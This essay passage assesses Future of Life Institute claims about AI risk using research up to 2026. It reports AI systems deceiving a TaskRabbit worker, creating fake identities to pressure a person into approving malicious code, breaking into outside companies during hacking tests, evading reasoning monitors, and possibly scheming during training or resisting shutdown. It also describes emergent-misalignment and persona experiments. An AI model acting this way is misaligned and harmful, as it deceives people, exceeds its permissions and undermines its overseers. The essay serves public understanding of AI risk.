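Consciousness can therefore still affect the risk through people's beliefs about it. A misaligned AI could make itself harder to switch off by claiming to suffer, and a false claim might work as well as a true one. People could also dismiss suffering that is real. VanRullen points out that a conscious and otherwise harmless AI might turn on humans because they mistreated it. Telling people that AI only seems conscious makes them more likely to dismiss real suffering, while telling them to take its suffering seriously encourages the delusions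 that Suleyman fears.

### No AI personhood

FLI now supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles that came out of a January meeting in New Orleans. Yoshua Bengio, Suleyman, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed it. Its "No AI Personhood" principle rules out legal personhood for AI systems and says developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood".

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property, signing contracts and suing people. Companies and some rivers have it. Brakel argues that AI is different because anyone can copy it. Principles like "one person, one vote" break down if somebody can create a million new persons overnight. A company could also set up an AI "person" to make its riskiest decisions and let it fail if they went wrong. It's also unclear whether a fine or the threat of being switched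 off would deter an AI. Brakel quotes Tegmark's view that granting robots rights "would be the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history".

The copying argument is strong against giving AI systems votes but weaker against a law that forbids cruelty to them. Such a law wouldn't require personhood, since animals have some legal protection even though they can't sign contracts.

The demand about design is harder to follow. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a critical forum post, argues that sentient AI would deserve personhood, so the principle amounts to a call not to build any. It suggests that existing liability law could handle companies that try to avoid responsibility. It also warns that sentience might emerge from current or future designs whether or not anyone wants it. Comșa thinks nobody can currently determine whether an AI system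 is conscious. If she is right, developers cannot reliably check whether they are complying.

In 2017 FLI treated consciousness as a distraction, and in 2026 it supports a principle that probably requires developers to avoid creating conscious AI. The two positions are compatible because the 2017 argument was only about whether consciousness makes AI dangerous to humans.

### Anthills and villains

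FLI calls the fear of machines turning evil a "red herring". It worries about competence instead, because a superintelligent AI is by definition very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

In the anthill analogy, the ants die because the dam builders are much more powerful, want the same land, and give the ants no weight in their plans. Tegmark makes a related point with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and lost his daughter as a result.

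The ant analogy shows that indifference is enough to cause disaster, but not that AI systems will be indifferent. Ants had no influence over what humans want, whereas people train AI systems and can try to make them care about human welfare.

A 2025 discovery made malice look more relevant to the risk. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it extra training on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

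*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with roughly 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Some were hostile or toxic, although the training examples were only about code.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in control experiments where Betley and colleagues used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational material. Flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user flawed code for no good reason.

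Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, called features. From 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples, then strengthened each one to see how it affected the model's answers.

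The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of the bad behaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. Imitating a villain makes the model more likely to write sabotaged code, so training it on sabotaged code strengthens its tendency to imitate one. That tendency then affects its answers on other subjects. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. In this case, training on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the effect.

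A later study, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), supports this account. It describes a group of internal patterns that existed before any fine-tuning on bad examples. Blocking these patterns throughout the fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

But training on villainous text may not be enough to make a model adopt the character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on human-written documents did not reliably adopt it, but models fine-tuned on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did. It seems that models learn about the villain from human writing, but adopt the character through practice at answering as the villain.

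None of this refutes FLI's main claim, because an AI doesn't need malice to be dangerous. The experiments show that a model can learn a malicious character from text and that a small amount of bad training can bring it out, but they don't show a machine coming to hate people by itself.

Still, calling malice a "red herring" is now too strong. FLI judges machines by their behaviour, and by that standard an AI agent that persistently acts like a villain is malicious, whatever it feels. Malice is better understood as one kind of misaligned goal. Someone could even cause it deliberately by slipping bad examples into a model's training data.

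Malice may not be the most likely form of misalignment. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They found no broad, cartoonish misalignment, but the models did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The models that broke into outside systems during security tests in 2026 also seem to have been pursuing their tasks recklessly, with no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone. Both cases look more like the dam builders, who flood an anthill to generate power, than like the villain.

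### What a missile lacks

FLI cites a heat-seeking missile as a counterexample to the belief that machines can't have goals. This argument relies on a definition in *Life 3.0*, where Tegmark calls behaviour goal-oriented if it is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. He counts anything that behaves this way as having a goal.

Saying that a heat-seeking missile is trying to hit a plane explains its path much more simply than tracing how heat reaches a sensor, a circuit processes the signal, and the fins move. You would have to trace those steps again each time the plane turned. The simpler explanation also predicts what the missile will do after the next turn. So the missile has a goal, and the pilot has good reason to fear it.

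This defeats the objection that machines can't have goals because they feel no sense of purpose. However, the definition is so broad that Tegmark even finds goal-oriented behaviour in the laws of physics. Light bends where it enters water, which gets it to its destination faster, just as a lifeguard can reach a swimmer sooner by running further along the beach before entering the water. Since light doesn't threaten humanity, having a goal in this sense can't be enough to make something a threat.

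A missile also lacks the abilities that worry Tegmark later in the book. It can't decide that it needs money or more computing power, and it won't resist an engineer who changes its target. In chapter 7 he argues that a superintelligent AI with almost any goal would resist shutdown, because it can't achieve much once it's switched off. Even an AI whose only goal was to minimize harm to humanity would defend itself, because it would expect people to harm each other more without it.

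Tegmark therefore divides the problem into getting AI to learn human goals, adopt them and keep them. He thinks the chance to give an AI its goals may be brief, because at first it is too dumb to understand people and later it may be too smart to let them change it. He also expects more intelligent systems to be more inclined to change their goals as they learn, which makes keeping good goals a separate difficulty.

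A missile's designers know its goal because they built it in, but AI developers often have to guess a model's goal. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that aims to help its users and a model that aims to get high scores will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations where the two aims conflict.

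Training can also change behaviour that the grader never scored. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. For each answer, the model received only a score from a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one narrow area, such as legal advice or car maintenance. As training went on, the model more often gave malicious or unethical answers to a broad set of other questions.

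The researchers rewarded bad answers on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. But it shows that developers can know exactly what a grader rewards and still be surprised by what the model does in other situations.

A model might also protect its goals from training. Developers rely on training to correct a model's mistakes, but a model that can tell when it is in training could give the expected answers just to keep its goals unchanged. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this kind of deception "scheming".

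The goals the model protected might be good. But if they differed from what its developers wanted, training might not remove the difference, and the developers would see no obvious sign of it in the model's answers.

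## Does a dangerous AI need a robot body, and could it control people?

An AI that kept a bad goal through training would still need some way to act on it, and the Future of Life Institute thinks an internet connection would be enough. With one, a superintelligent AI might outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, out-manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people can't understand. Even if nobody could build robots, a rich enough AI could pay or manipulate people to do its physical work without their realising it.

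An AI can steal, spy and commit fraud entirely through computers. Without a robot body, it would need people to carry out physical tasks, so FLI's claim that a dangerous AI doesn't need a body depends partly on its claim that AI could control people. FLI supports the second claim by pointing out that humans control tigers by being smarter. If people are no longer the smartest beings on the planet, they might also lose control of it.

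Both entries were thought experiments in 2017. AI systems can now use the internet by themselves, and researchers have measured how well they persuade people.

### Intrusions during security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that the models apparently acted on their own in attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for their task.

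Anthropic then searched its own records and found four intrusions by Claude models, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses. All four happened in exercises where a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the models connected. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits, and Anthropic was running them without its usual safeguards against hacking.

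Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

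Anthropic first treated the cases as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it had changed its view by September. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

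Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. It found no evidence that they tried to hide what they had done or had any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently.

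Meta reported a similar case in August. One of its models got online through a misconfigured test that an outside security company, Irregular, was running, and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Google also confirmed intrusions, which The Indian Express reported in September under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

FLI was right that an AI can do real damage without a body. But people had asked these models to hack something, removed their safeguards and, in most cases, connected them to the internet by mistake. The incidents are good evidence of what AI systems can do online, but much weaker evidence that one would start an attack without being asked to hack something. Stealing data is also much less than controlling the financial markets.

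### Money and borrowed hands

There is less evidence that an AI could pay people to work for it. During its intrusion, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but both attempts failed, so it found a free email provider instead.

The model looked for money without being told to, because money would have helped with its task. This is a small example of instrumental convergence. The model couldn't afford a phone number, so it had far less money than FLI's "super-wealthy" AI.

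AI systems have had more success at getting people to help. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described a test in which the model asked a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers set up the situation, but the worker was an unwitting helper of the kind FLI had in mind.

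A more worrying case came from the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026. During the institute's hacking tests, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so a faulty set-up can't explain what happened.

AI systems can also mislead the software that watches them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or serious recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as part of a simulation.

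### How well AI persuades people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

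The AI systems did better than every group of human persuaders, even though the debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics. The researchers also paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
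| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

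The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Making more claims made it more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people were bad at noticing the inaccurate ones. This fits the tiger analogy only loosely, since a fast and tireless talker could persuade people in the same way without being smarter than they are.

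Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

To control people, an AI has to change what they do as well as what they think. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But success at changing attitudes did not predict success at changing behaviour, so we can't judge how well an AI could get people to act from studies of opinions alone.

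Everyone in these experiments had agreed to the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

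Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Only months earlier, Kalla had co-written one such study with Chen and Le, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

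*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly found little effect in real elections, the American midterms. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an AI-generated advert is very different from a conversation. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more useful. When one campaign used them to text voters, only 1.7% replied.

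These results are reassuring about elections, but less so about control of AI. To sway an election, a persuader has to reach millions of people who don't want to listen. An AI agent that wants malicious code approved has to persuade only one person, who may be obliged to read its messages, and it doesn't matter if that person changes their mind a month later.

The experiments may also underestimate what a dishonest system could do, because most of them tested open argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. FLI's text is about manipulation, which is also what the agent with the fake identities used.

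### Cats, emus and tigers

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the best-known case against the idea that intelligence brings control. He asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cats his whole career and still be unable to persuade the cat to get in. Cegłowski thought an AI on a server would face the same problem, because it would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. A body might not help much either, since even a muscular Einstein would have to use force, and the cat could put up a good fight.

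His third example is the Australian army's 1930s campaign against emus. The soldiers had trucks and machine guns, but the emus scattered and the army gave up.

The examples are evidence against the view that a smarter being always gets its way. But FLI says only that "it's possible that we might also cede control", and a few animals that resist people can't refute a claim about what is possible. The cat also has less control than the story suggests. It can refuse to get into the carrier one afternoon, but its owner decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens.

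Cegłowski's comparison is also less convincing now because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and talk to people in their own language. He doubted that a vastly smarter machine could think like a human, any more than humans can think like cats. But people, unlike cats, can follow an argument, and the persuasion experiments show that AI systems can already change some people's minds.

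His better argument against the tiger analogy is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as something a single mind has, when much of it belongs to a whole civilisation. If you left Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip. A clever person alone with a tiger would also be in serious trouble. Humans control tigers with guns, fences and laws, which many people developed over many generations.

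This makes it harder for one isolated AI to take over, but AI systems can use human knowledge and tools, and companies can run many copies of the same model. People do have an advantage that tigers never had, because they build the AI systems, own the computers and can still decide what to connect them to.

The control entry is correct as a claim about possibility, but it doesn't give a probability. The infographic's shorter version, "intelligence enables control", could easily be read as a stronger claim than the one in FLI's text.

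### Weapons that are robots

On its longer introductory page, FLI lists two ways experts think AI is most likely to become dangerous. An AI could be given a beneficial task but use a destructive method to achieve it, or AI could be used in autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without human intervention. Many of these weapons are robots, but a few paragraphs later FLI says that robots are not the main concern.

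The two passages are about different dangers. The list is about superintelligence with misaligned goals, while an autonomous weapon can be dangerous when it does exactly what its owner wants. The Future of Life Institute says this risk exists even with narrow AI, which can do only one kind of task. It warns that such weapons could cause mass casualties in the wrong hands, and that their designers would make them hard to switch off so that an enemy couldn't disable them. Still, someone who read only the infographic could easily conclude that tabloids made up the danger of killer robots.

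In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The Kargu-2 can attack without a data link to an operator, but the panel did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software can guide them through the last part of an attack after jamming cuts off the pilot.

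In these cases people decided to launch the weapons, and nothing close to superintelligence was involved. Jamming also gives armies a practical reason to remove the human operator, which supports FLI's warning about weapons that are hard to call back.

Armed drones also weaken the claim that a misaligned AI would need people to carry out physical actions for it. If it could break into military systems, it could use robots that armies had already built. Weapons that work without a data link might be harder to take over this way, but they would also be harder for their owners to stop.
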